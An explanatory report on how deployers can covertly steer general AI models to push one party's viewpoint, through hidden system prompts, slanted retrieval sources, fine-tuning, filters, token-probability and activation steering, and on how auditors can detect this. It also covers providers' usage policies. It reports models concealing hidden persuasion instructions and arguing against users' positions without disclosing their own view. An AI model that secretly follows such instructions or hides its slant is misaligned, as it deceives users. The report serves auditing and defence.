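# Detecting when a deployer has repurposed a general AI model to push one party's viewpoint

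## Who is involved and what counts as pushing a viewpoint

A language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer. A few companies train the large general models, and many other organisations build products on them, such as search tools, tutoring apps, customer-service agents and chatbots for political campaigns. These organisations also decide how their products behave, and can set them to favour one party, company or government. Some do this openly. If they don't disclose it, anyone who suspects a slant has to judge from the product's answers, which are weaker evidence than they appear.

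People ask these products political questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a Princeton research group, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asked.

### The parties

In an invented example, a website offers renters a free chatbot that answers questions about deposits, repairs and eviction notices. The front page describes it as independent and neutral. A small advice organisation runs the site with money from Party A, which wants a legal cap on yearly rent increases. Party B opposes the cap and would rather subsidise new building. In instructions that visitors cannot see, the organisation tells the chatbot to present the cap as the remedy whenever a question touches on rent levels, and to dwell on the drawbacks of other proposals. The legal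 advice itself is sound. A renter who asks whether a 12% increase is lawful gets a correct answer, followed by two sentences on how a cap would have prevented the increase.

The advice organisation gets its model from an *upstream provider*, a company that makes a general model and supplies it to others through an API (a connection over which one program sends text to another and gets text back), through a cloud host, or as a file to download. The advice organisation is the *deployer*, since it builds the product and decides how to configure it. Party A, whose viewpoint the product promotes, is the *patron*. The *deployment* is everything the renter interacts with, from the model and its instructions to the source documents, filters and web page. *Steering* means configuring a deployment so that its answers favour the patron. A platform, such as an app store or a social network, carries the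 product to its users. The auditor may be a journalist, an academic or a regulator, and usually has only *black-box access*, which means sending questions and reading answers.

In practice, one firm can hold several roles at once. xAI, for example, both trains the Grok models and runs the Grok chatbot. A deployer can also be its own patron, the party that gains from the slant. In other cases the patron is only indirectly involved. Lobby groups can produce AI attack material for political parties that keep their distance from it, as Victoria University of Wellington's *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ’s rules aren’t ready* (2026) points out. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that some US candidates may not know that the contractors who build their websites use AI. Gaining from a slant is therefore a reason to suspect a party, but not proof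 that it was responsible.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To take invented figures, after the words "the best way to keep rents down is to", a model might put 30% on "build" and 20% on "cap", with the rest spread over thousands of alternatives. Those probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training. A deployer who wants "cap" to come up more often can therefore change the text or the weights. With enough control over the software that runs the model, it can also adjust the probabilities just before each draw.

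Deployers usually change the text with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that they place ahead of every conversation. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system prompt tells the model to provide healthy recipes. When the user asks what to cook, the model suggests something healthy, and the user never sees the instruction. The provider's instructions rank above the deployer's, which rank above the user's. Each party mostly sees only the instructions it wrote, and users see neither the provider's nor the deployer's.

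Asking the chatbot for its instructions reveals little. Companies generally keep system prompts private, and most platforms tell their models to conceal them, according to research cited in *From Bias to Positionality* (2026). Neumann and colleagues found that Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models offered deployers suggested wording that has the model decline to discuss its rules because they are confidential.

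*Retrieval* also changes the text the model receives. The deployment searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which answers from them. Wahl.chat, a German voter-information tool, fetches excerpts from party programmes and has OpenAI's GPT-4o write answers from them, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *Wahl.chat*. Whoever picks the collection has considerable influence over the answer, even without writing any instructions about it.

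*Fine-tuning* instead changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the answers the deployer wants. The model then tends to give such answers even without instructions to do so. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service. Deployers can also do it on their own machines if the model has *open weights*, meaning parameters that anyone may download and run.

People can therefore learn rather little about a product from the name of its model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists eight components that jointly produce what a user reads, and the base model's weights are one of them. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, once through DeepSeek's own service and once through Amazon's cloud. DeepSeek's version differed clearly from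 the other models in the comparison, but Amazon's did not.

### Why general models make this cheap

The general model is the expensive part of a chatbot, and the upstream provider has already paid for it. The deployer adds instructions in ordinary language, and perhaps a folder of documents. Five students built wahl.chat, and a deployer could make a neutral tool of that kind partisan by changing a paragraph of instructions or shortening the list of sources. A small group can even change the model's weights. Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small open-weight model from Meta on a single graphics processor, using evasive answers copied from DeepSeek's service, and their tests detected the difference after one pass through the training data.

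It also helps that general models will argue for almost anything on request. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six current models to make the case for each side of 220 contested questions. On a scale where 4 means that the argument follows the request completely, the average was 3.87, and the side a model itself preferred left almost no trace. Nobody needs to break a model to get one-sided text out of it. (Those were plain requests for an argument. An advice product with a hidden instruction is a different setting, and the same study found the models less pliable when a user asked for advice.)

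Vector Political, an American campaign vendor, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in roughly the first half of 2026 and that its bots had held over 20,000 conversations with voters (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). Separate experiments test how far such conversations change people's minds.

### Cases that look alike from outside

Suppose an auditor asks the renters' assistant fifty questions and the answers seem to favor the rent cap. Hidden instructions would explain that, but so would several arrangements that are not covert.

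The plainest case is open advocacy, in which a product favours a side and carries its name. Bernews' *PLP Releases AI Policy Chatbot* (2025) reported that Bermuda's Progressive Labour Party released a chatbot about its own record and platform before the 2025 election. The youth wing of Tanzania's ruling party launched one to answer questions about the party's manifesto, according to The Citizen, and the AI version of the British MP Mark Sewards explains Labour's official positions on a limited set of topics, according to PoliticsHome. The renters' assistant would also be open advocacy, even with the same answers, if Party A put its logo on it and called it Party A's guide to renting.

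Labels can tell users less than they need, though. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must reveal in the first message that a voter is texting with a virtual assistant. The message need not say who pays for the assistant, and a Cleveland woman who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR that she has "no idea who's on the other side". A rule requiring disclosure of bots would not help the renters, who already know they are talking to one.

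Most deployers want their product to stay on topic, and many want it to stay out of politics, which is ordinary customisation. A bank's chatbot that will not discuss abortion is not promoting anyone's view on it. General-purpose chatbots also avoid political topics. In the audit *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Google's Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections, while ChatGPT answered most of them. The audit favours strict and consistent refusal as a guard against propaganda and false information. Such refusal is innocent because it is consistent. A renters' assistant could decline all questions about housing policy out of caution, but declining only the questions that embarrass Party A would favour that party.

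Refusals can also protect the deployer itself. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked Meta's chatbot 50 questions on sensitive subjects concerning Meta, and its answers differed from those of other models in nearly every category. Llama 4, the openly released version of the same model, did not show this pattern. The researchers decline to call this improper, since a company may have legal or organisational reasons for limiting what its product will discuss.

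A lean inherited from the base model is the hardest case to tell from steering. A *lean* is a measured tendency to treat one political side better than the other on matched questions. Mainstream chatbots have tended to score left of centre on political quizzes, and most of the seven tested in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, some time after September 2025, still did. Quizzes are a crude measure because people rarely ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with 62 statements. Pradhan and colleagues ran a test closer to how people use an advice product. They made each model choose a side on a question, then started a fresh conversation and posed the question as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through.

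On public policy, three of the six models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B) mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Across all topics, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the model had privately picked the other side, compared with 16% when it agreed with the user. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view.

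A renters' assistant built on such a model could nudge people toward or away from a rent cap even if nobody instructed it to, and to the renter this would feel the same as covert steering. The model can slant its answers by adding more caveats to one side's arguments than to the other's. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found this pattern in leading models and describes it as hard for users to notice in any single response.

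The remaining case is undisclosed steering for a patron, which is what the renters' assistant does. In a real example from February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the change, and Fortune (2025) reported that a cofounder said an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation. One sentence was enough to introduce the bias, and users caught it only because xAI leaves Grok's prompts open to inspection, which most deployers don't do.

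### What an accuser has to show

Someone who accuses the advice organisation of covertly pushing Party A's policy is making four claims at once:

1. The assistant's answers differ from those of a fair comparison.
2. The difference favours one side.
3. The deployer caused it.
4. Nobody told the users.

The first claim is framed as a comparison because there is no agreed neutral answer to measure against. Brookings notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum abandon the idea, measuring only how far one deployment differs from a set of others. The result depends on which models are in the set. Theirs were mostly Western, and they say that different baselines could give different results on China. A bare model, with no instructions, isn't necessarily a fair baseline either. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, on one test of whether a model's own values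 affect its answers, adding the published system prompt of Anthropic's consumer chatbot cut the measured bias by more than half for two Claude models. Because an innocent system prompt can change a model's bias, an accuser who compares a finished product with a bare model will sometimes find a difference that isn't evidence of pushing a viewpoint.

To show that the answers favor Party A, the accuser has to show that they treat Party A's cap more favorably than Party B's building subsidy on questions that match in every other respect. Showing that the answers differ from the comparison is not enough, because they can be shorter, more cautious or more legalistic without helping Party A.

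Most accusations will get stuck on proving what caused the slant. It may come from the base model, or outsiders may have planted it. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reported that a candidate for Missouri's legislature changed what chatbots told voters about him by publishing a question-and-answer page on his campaign site. The user can also be a source. When the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, answers shifted slightly toward the user's party with the memory feature switched on. Camargo points out that detecting a shift in behaviour does not identify the component responsible. A borderline case is a deployer that tried several models and kept the one whose answers happened to favour rent caps, which would have caused the slant without writing any instructions.

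The last claim depends on what users could have known. A funding notice on the front page would defeat it, but a clause deep in the terms of service might not.

The evidence for these claims can be uneven, as it is for Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In August 2025, it launched a search tool built on the API of Perplexity, an AI search company. For *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), Axios reporters asked the tool and Perplexity's public site the same seven questions. The two sets of sources did not overlap, and Fox News was the most common or only source for every Truth Social answer, so the tool's sources clearly favoured one side. The answers, however, were mostly similar, and the tool still scored left of centre when Brookings later ran its quizzes. Perplexity said that any limit on sources would be set on Truth Social's side,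 which is credible, though Perplexity has an interest in saying so as the supplier. Truth Social's announcement mentioned no restriction, and its parent company did not reply to Axios.

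## How a deployer can make a general model favour one side

The organisation behind the renters' assistant steered it with hidden instructions, the method that requires the fewest resources. The table below compares this method with the alternatives. Only a deployer that runs the model on its own machines can use the last two. One changes the probabilities of the next token, and the other changes the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes from the text to produce those probabilities.

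| Layer | What the deployer supplies | Effect on answers | Access and cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A paragraph or more of instructions | Changes stance, emphasis and which subjects come up | Any API customer; some extra text to process with each request | The instructions, in the deployer's files and in every request; they sometimes leak |
| Retrieval | A document collection or a list of permitted sites | Answers follow the balance of the sources | Any deployer with a search step; a document store | The collection, the search settings and any citations |
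| Fine-tuning | Example answers or a body of text | Shifts the model's defaults, often beyond the topics in the training data | A provider's training service, or open weights and a graphics processor | Training files, job records and a new set of weights; nothing in the prompt |
| Filters and refusals | A list of topics, or a second model that checks text | Removes answers or parts of them | Any deployer; one extra check per message | Repeated refusals, gaps and filter logs |
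| Token probabilities | A scoring rule and a strength | Makes some framings likelier than others | Control of the software that runs the model | Code and settings; nothing in the prompt |
| Activations | A direction in the model's internal numbers | Pushes the text toward one side, unreliably | Open weights and technical skill | Code and a small file of numbers; nothing in the prompt |

### Covert instructions in ordinary use

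Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran something close to a live test of a hidden system prompt in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the system prompt for 1,422 of the 3,160 participants included one extra paragraph. It told the model to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, but they could not see the instruction.

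The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In simulated exchanges, DeepSeek argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 cases and Claude in 53 of 60. DeepSeek also kept its instruction to argue that side confidential when asked about it.

In live use, however, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject. The group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). The instruction deliberately allowed only one brief mention per conversation, so a deployer who pushed harder might have more effect, but would also be easier to catch. On a five-point scale, participants rated even this version about an eighth of a point higher than the unmodified chatbot for how biased it felt and how much it seemed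 to be trying to persuade them.

Swapping the side in an instruction also changes how often and how directly the model argues. With an early draft of the instruction, the model raised universal basic income (UBI) in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for it and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. After the researchers adjusted the wording to reduce this gap, the model still tended to argue for UBI directly, while its arguments against often began by conceding the benefits. A patron whose view conflicts with the model's habits therefore gets weaker advocacy.

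The interface matters too. After five weeks, only a third of the treated participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Three weeks later, 60% had. Every group saw the same additions, which contained no arguments. They only made people more likely to start a conversation in which the hidden instruction applied.

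### How far a prompt can move political answers

The UBI instruction concerned one policy. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the political range a system prompt can reach by giving models whole political identities. The researchers wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words each, covering four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. Seven commercial models rated 70 political statements on a five-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, under each persona and under a plain baseline prompt. Ten repetitions gave 63,700 answers in total.

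The answers place a model on an economic scale and a social scale, each running from 0 to 100. The first column below gives the model's distance from its baseline position, averaged over the 12 personas. For example, a model that moves 30 points on the economic scale and 10 on the social one is √(30² + 10²), or about 32 points, from its baseline. The second column comes from a follow-up with four personas that each combined an economic position with a view on government authority. It gives the area enclosed by the model's four resulting positions as a share of the square formed by the two scales.

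| Model | Average movement (points) | Share of the square covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% |

No model kept the same position across personas. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for under 3% of either. The persona's share is large partly because the researchers picked personas that span the spectrum. The model's small share is better evidence, since a model that stuck to its own position would have raised it. Prompt length doesn't explain the shifts either. A persona with no political content, but as long as the most radical ones, moved DeepSeek by 4 points, compared with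 an average of 38 for the four extreme personas.

The models resisted mainly when given combined personas. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their starting positions when asked to be, for example, both economically left and authoritarian, which is why their shares in the table are so small. More radical personas also did not always shift the models further. Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok moved less under the most radical economic-left persona than under the next milder one.

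The models moved further when steered to the economic right than to the left, mostly because of where they started. The hardline economic-right persona moved them 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Six of the seven models began on the economic left, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target. The left-wing persona still brought them closer to its target, leaving them 8 points away, compared with 11 for the right-wing persona.

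The personas also changed the models' scores on scales that the prompts didn't cover. In the follow-up, the prompts included no position on social questions, yet each model's social score varied by 32 to 62 points depending on which of the four personas it was given. A deployer who wants to favour one policy would use a narrower instruction than a complete political identity, and that instruction may affect other topics less.

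Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, seem at first to contradict all this. They put 200 yes-or-no questions to a range of models, told each one in the system prompt to answer from the left or from the right, and compared the results. Most models barely changed, GPT-4.1 among them, and spelling out a position on nine topics made little difference. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 2B. Placing a few example questions with partisan answers in the user's message worked much better, and each added example increased the shift. (A deployer can do this too, since its software assembles the whole request.)

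Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer. The GPT-5 and Gemma models passed this check, but most models appeared to move in the opposite direction to the one intended. One simple explanation is that the examples had changed how readily a model said yes, whatever the question. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included such questionnaires.

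The studies probably disagree largely because they tested different models. Eight of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used personas, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reached 49% of the political map and the 8-billion version reached 35%. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found the same pattern with size, most clearly among Gemma models. Size can't explain all of the disagreement, because tiny Gemma 2 moved and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B hardly did in English. Still, a deployer that buys access to a current commercial model will probably get results closer to those of Bućan and colleagues.

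### What questionnaires leave out

All of these prompt studies made the model pick a label, whereas in ordinary conversation it can set out both sides or attach conditions. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their format may exaggerate steering by turning a mixed view into a definite answer. Their models chose "neutral" for 38% of items at baseline and for under 2% when prompted to answer as radical economic leftists, and it is hard to know how much of that shift would remain in free text.

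Questionnaires can also understate steering. An item about rent caps cannot measure whether an assistant brings them up unasked, which was the only steering method in the UBI experiment. It also cannot measure which argument an assistant puts first, how many caveats it gives each side or what it leaves out. The renters' assistant could answer "neutral" on every item and still end each reply about a rent increase with two sentences in favour of the cap.

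Scores from neutrally worded survey items also describe a kind of conversation that many users never have. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics, using multiple choice and free text. Replacing a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points on a five-point scale against 0.74 for changes of wording, and the effect was particularly strong in free text. However, the opposing assumptions came in separately written questions, so some of that difference may reflect agreement with the assumption itself.

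### The choice of sources

A deployer that uses retrieval can keep its instructions fair and still favour one side by slanting the documents the model retrieves. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured how little this takes. To a store of about 52,000 documents, they added others that argued one side of each of 42 contested topics, and then asked 210 questions. The system passed the five best-matching documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the answer. Another model graded each answer as +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

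With seven supporting documents added per topic, the average grade was +0.373, meaning that supportive answers outnumbered opposed ones by 37 percentage points. With seven opposing documents, it was −0.325. The seven added documents averaged 18.9% of the supporting and opposing documents on a topic. Even two per topic moved the average grade to +0.115 when they were supporting and −0.129 when they were opposing. Four models from other companies shifted in the same directions, although Gemma 4 moved only slightly when the added documents were opposing.

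None of this required falsehoods. Human reviewers examined 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that each argued one side using claims its sources supported. In the experiment's scenario, an outsider slips documents into someone else's collection, but a deployer owns the collection and can also leave documents out.

A deployer could publish a balanced system prompt and still slant the product through the choice of documents given to the model. When Yang and colleagues told the model to weigh both sides equally, the average fell only from +0.373 to +0.256 in one direction and moved from −0.325 to −0.291 in the other. When they instead chose two documents for, two against and one neutral, without that instruction, the averages moved to +0.153 and +0.038.

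A model can still give a slanted answer from a balanced collection, though, so an investigator can't infer from the answer alone that the collection was slanted. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same issue for each of 1,907 questions. They broke the articles into single facts and marked those whose selection could sway a reader. The models' answers drew these facts more often from some leanings than from others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, but the leaning they favoured often differed. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts counted as slanted, so small differences may be unreliable.

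Selecting a model's sources leaves plenty of evidence, including the documents themselves, the search settings, and often citations that users can see. In the Truth Social case, the citations revealed the selection even though the answers mostly did not.

### Further training

Fine-tuning data can look unremarkable. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation checks. The trained models also shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and they shifted further than the original model did when given the same examples in a prompt. Some outputs endorsed political violence. Scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so an ordinary quality check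 would have missed the change.

That spillover makes it harder for a patron to shift a model's views on one subject unnoticed, because its answers on other subjects change too. If an assistant meant for questions about rent has unusual views on criminal sentencing, an investigator has some reason to suspect training, although broad persona prompts also cause spillover.

A deployer can also train a model on a body of text instead of written answers. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on political text, one from Wikipedia and the other from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. In simulated debates, the Wikipedia version came to agree with left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than with right-wing users. The Grokipedia version came to agree with right-wing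 users more often, by 1.2 points.

OpenAI has restricted self-service fine-tuning since issuing a notice in May 2026. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, according to the notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A deployer that trains an open-weight model itself keeps the training files and the altered weights, and outside companies may have no record of the training.

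### Filters and refusals

A filter blocks or removes text going into or coming out of the model. It can be a list of forbidden words or a second, smaller model that checks whether each message is allowed. The organisation behind the renters' assistant could use one to block awkward questions and to delete any paragraph favourable to building subsidies.

Filters can also make other kinds of steering seem more natural. In the UBI experiment, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each mention of UBI fitted the conversation. If a mention in the closing paragraph seemed forced, the software removed the paragraph before the participant saw it. Velez and colleagues used this filter to keep the chatbot sounding natural, and a covert operator could use one for the same purpose.

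Blocking is comparatively easy to notice from outside because the same refusal keeps appearing on the same subjects. Deleting part of an answer is harder to notice, but if both the model's original answer and the version the user read have been kept, an investigator can compare them to see exactly what the filter removed.

### Changing the odds of each word

Whoever runs the model can steer it without adding or removing any text. Before a model draws its next token, it gives every candidate a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Camargo describes a rule that changes the scores in between:

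adjusted score = model score + λ × steering score

The steering score measures how well a candidate serves the desired framing, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering. The *served distribution* is the resulting set of probabilities, which is what users receive. In it, each candidate's probability is proportional to its original probability under the model multiplied by e^(λ × steering score), where e is about 2.718. When λ = 0, the probabilities are the same as the original model's.

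Suppose a renter asks what a cap on rent increases would do, and the model can open with either of two accurate statements. It can present the cap as a *safeguard* that protects tenants from sudden rises, or as a *burden* that adds costs for landlords and may discourage building. For simplicity, this example treats the opening as a single choice, with invented model scores of 1.0 for safeguard and 1.2 for burden. The deployer gives the safeguard framing a steering score of 1 and the burden framing a steering score of 0.

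| λ | Adjusted score, safeguard | Adjusted score, burden | Chance of safeguard | Chance of burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 86% | 14% |

In the middle row, e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^1.2 is 3.32, so the safeguard framing gets 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 3.32), or 69%.

Suppose an answer contains five such choices, all independent. Without steering, about 2% of answers would use the safeguard framing all five times, compared with about 16% at λ = 1. The other 84% of steered answers would still contain at least one point about burdens, so a user who looks for the other side will usually find it. The deployer has shifted the emphasis without making a false statement or banning a word. A ban would set the probability of some words to zero, which testers could detect.

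In practice, the hard part is computing the steering score, because framings aren't labelled and the software has to score unfinished sentences. Camargo suggests that a classifier could do this, and cites watermarking as evidence that companies can adjust token choices at scale. Watermarking systems make a model more likely to choose certain tokens, in a pattern that software can later recognise. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any major provider steers political answers this way.

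The rule adds nothing to the prompt, so users have no hidden text to extract, but it does exist as code and settings on the deployer's machines. Response times or access to the token probabilities might also reveal it, though Camargo proves that such a rule cannot be distinguished from a differently trained model by outputs alone.

### Changing the model's internal numbers

The last method intervenes earlier in the computation, by changing the model's activations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text from the US Congress to look for a partisan pattern in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. A single direction at layer 18 separated Republican from Democratic text. Given one passage from each party, it ranked the pair correctly about 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activations' component along that direction while the model was writing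 systematically shifted its output.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, likewise shifted models' answers to a political questionnaire in several languages by intervening in their activations. Neither method retrains the model. Once someone has found the right direction, the deployer stores it as a list of numbers and adds it to the activations each time the model runs, which takes little extra computation.

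Changing a model's internal numbers to favour one side may not work reliably. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), the same push produced partisan text in a base model but balanced text in the version trained to follow instructions, even though the internal partisan score moved equally in both. Tam did get shifts from an instruction-following model, perhaps because that experiment pushed along the whole partisan direction, while *The Neutral Mask* used narrower directions tied to particular policies. A deployer would have to check the model's output, since a large internal change may not affect the text users read.

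## What providers' rules forbid and allow

Most deployers steer someone else's model, so they must also follow the provider's usage policy, a list of forbidden and restricted uses that every customer accepts. A customer who breaks the policy can lose access. OpenAI forbids campaigning at scale even when the campaigner is open about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now allows most campaigning but forbids hiding who is behind it.

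### OpenAI's ban on campaigning at scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage voting. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure (a proposal that voters decide directly), even if the advocacy is only implied. The ban applies to every user, including small advice organisations and political parties.

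The forbidden uses on the help page include public-facing campaign chatbots and campaign emails, texts, robocalls and social media posts. Campaigns also may not use the models to decide which voter should get which message, or to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. Vector Political's text conversations with voters would break these rules if they ran on an OpenAI model. So would a party's chatbot, like the one Bermuda's Progressive Labour Party released, if it promoted the party.

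Campaign staff may still use the models to write internal memos, summarise polls, plan budgets and draft speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also allows translation and everyday writing. A sentence in favour of a rent cap is therefore acceptable in a candidate's speech but not in a mass email. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that produces messages at scale or automates sending them, but it gives no number for "scale".

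OpenAI presents these limits as a precaution meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman, was challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Phillips, hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that answered voters' questions as if it were him. A super PAC is a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Dean.Bot used OpenAI's technology and carried a disclaimer that it was an AI.

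The election rules OpenAI had set out days earlier prohibited campaign applications and chatbots that imitate real people, according to CoinGeek's *OpenAI pledges to stamp out election disinformation with ChatGPT*. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had suspended Delphi's account for breaking both rules, and that Delphi had taken the bot down.

The disclaimer made no difference, because both rules applied whether or not the bot had fooled anyone. OpenAI only had to establish that the bot campaigned for a candidate and spoke as him, which anyone could see by using it. OpenAI penalized Delphi, which held the account, and not the super PAC that had commissioned the bot. The super PAC had already asked Delphi to switch to open-source technology, which would have taken the bot outside OpenAI's rules.

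### Anthropic's move from banning advocacy to banning deception

Anthropic's rules were at least as strict at the time. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) ruled out campaigning and lobbying, and barred candidates from using Claude to build chatbots that pretend to be them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, barred users from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position". It also counted trying to sway public opinion on specific legislation as lobbying. Read literally, the policy barred a tenant from using Claude to write to a newspaper in favour of a rent cap.

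Anthropic dropped the blanket ban in September 2025 after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing (*Usage policy update*, 2025). The new rules prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes, and targeting individual voters. By April 2026, Anthropic was testing whether Claude would help with campaign content. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 600 test prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and gives creating campaign content as an example of a legitimate request.

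Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the previous version and found that Anthropic had removed the ban on personalised campaign targeting. Anthropic had also stopped treating automatically published news and media content as a high-risk use, which requires human review and disclosure of AI involvement.

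The rules on deception, by contrast, became more detailed. Anthropic had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It gathered its scattered rules against this into one section, which covers political and commercial deception alike, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not:

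- misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers;
- spread content through supposedly independent sites or accounts to hide that it comes from one source;
- plant content that misrepresents its origin where search engines and AI systems will draw on it;
- build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns.

The sponsorship rule comes closest to describing covert steering for a patron. The rule on planted content covers patrons who try to influence other companies' chatbots by creating websites that falsely appear independent. It would not cover the Missouri candidate who changed chatbots' answers by publishing a question-and-answer page, because the page was on his own campaign site.

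Separate election provisions forbid customers to send voters automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin, or to run systems that falsely appear to speak for a real candidate. The second provision would forbid presenting Dean.Bot as Phillips himself, but a clearly labelled imitation might be acceptable.

### Google and the open-weight models

The other relevant terms, Google's and Meta's, are closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI barred undisclosed impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim was to deceive, but it did not ban campaigning as such. Meta's use policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, forbids intentional deception, including disinformation, impersonation and fake online engagement, and also has no general ban on campaigning.

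DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. A deployer that runs R1 on its own machines can make it promote one party's viewpoint without breaking the licence. If the deployer rents the model through a cloud host, the host's terms may still apply.

### Three versions of the renters' assistant

Suppose Party A pays for three versions of the renters' assistant that all argue for the rent cap. The first carries Party A's name and logo. The second claims to be independent and tells renters who want a cap to back Party A. The third also claims to be independent but, like the original assistant, argues for the cap without mentioning a party. The table applies the providers' written political rules to each version, but these are interpretations, and a provider could decide differently.

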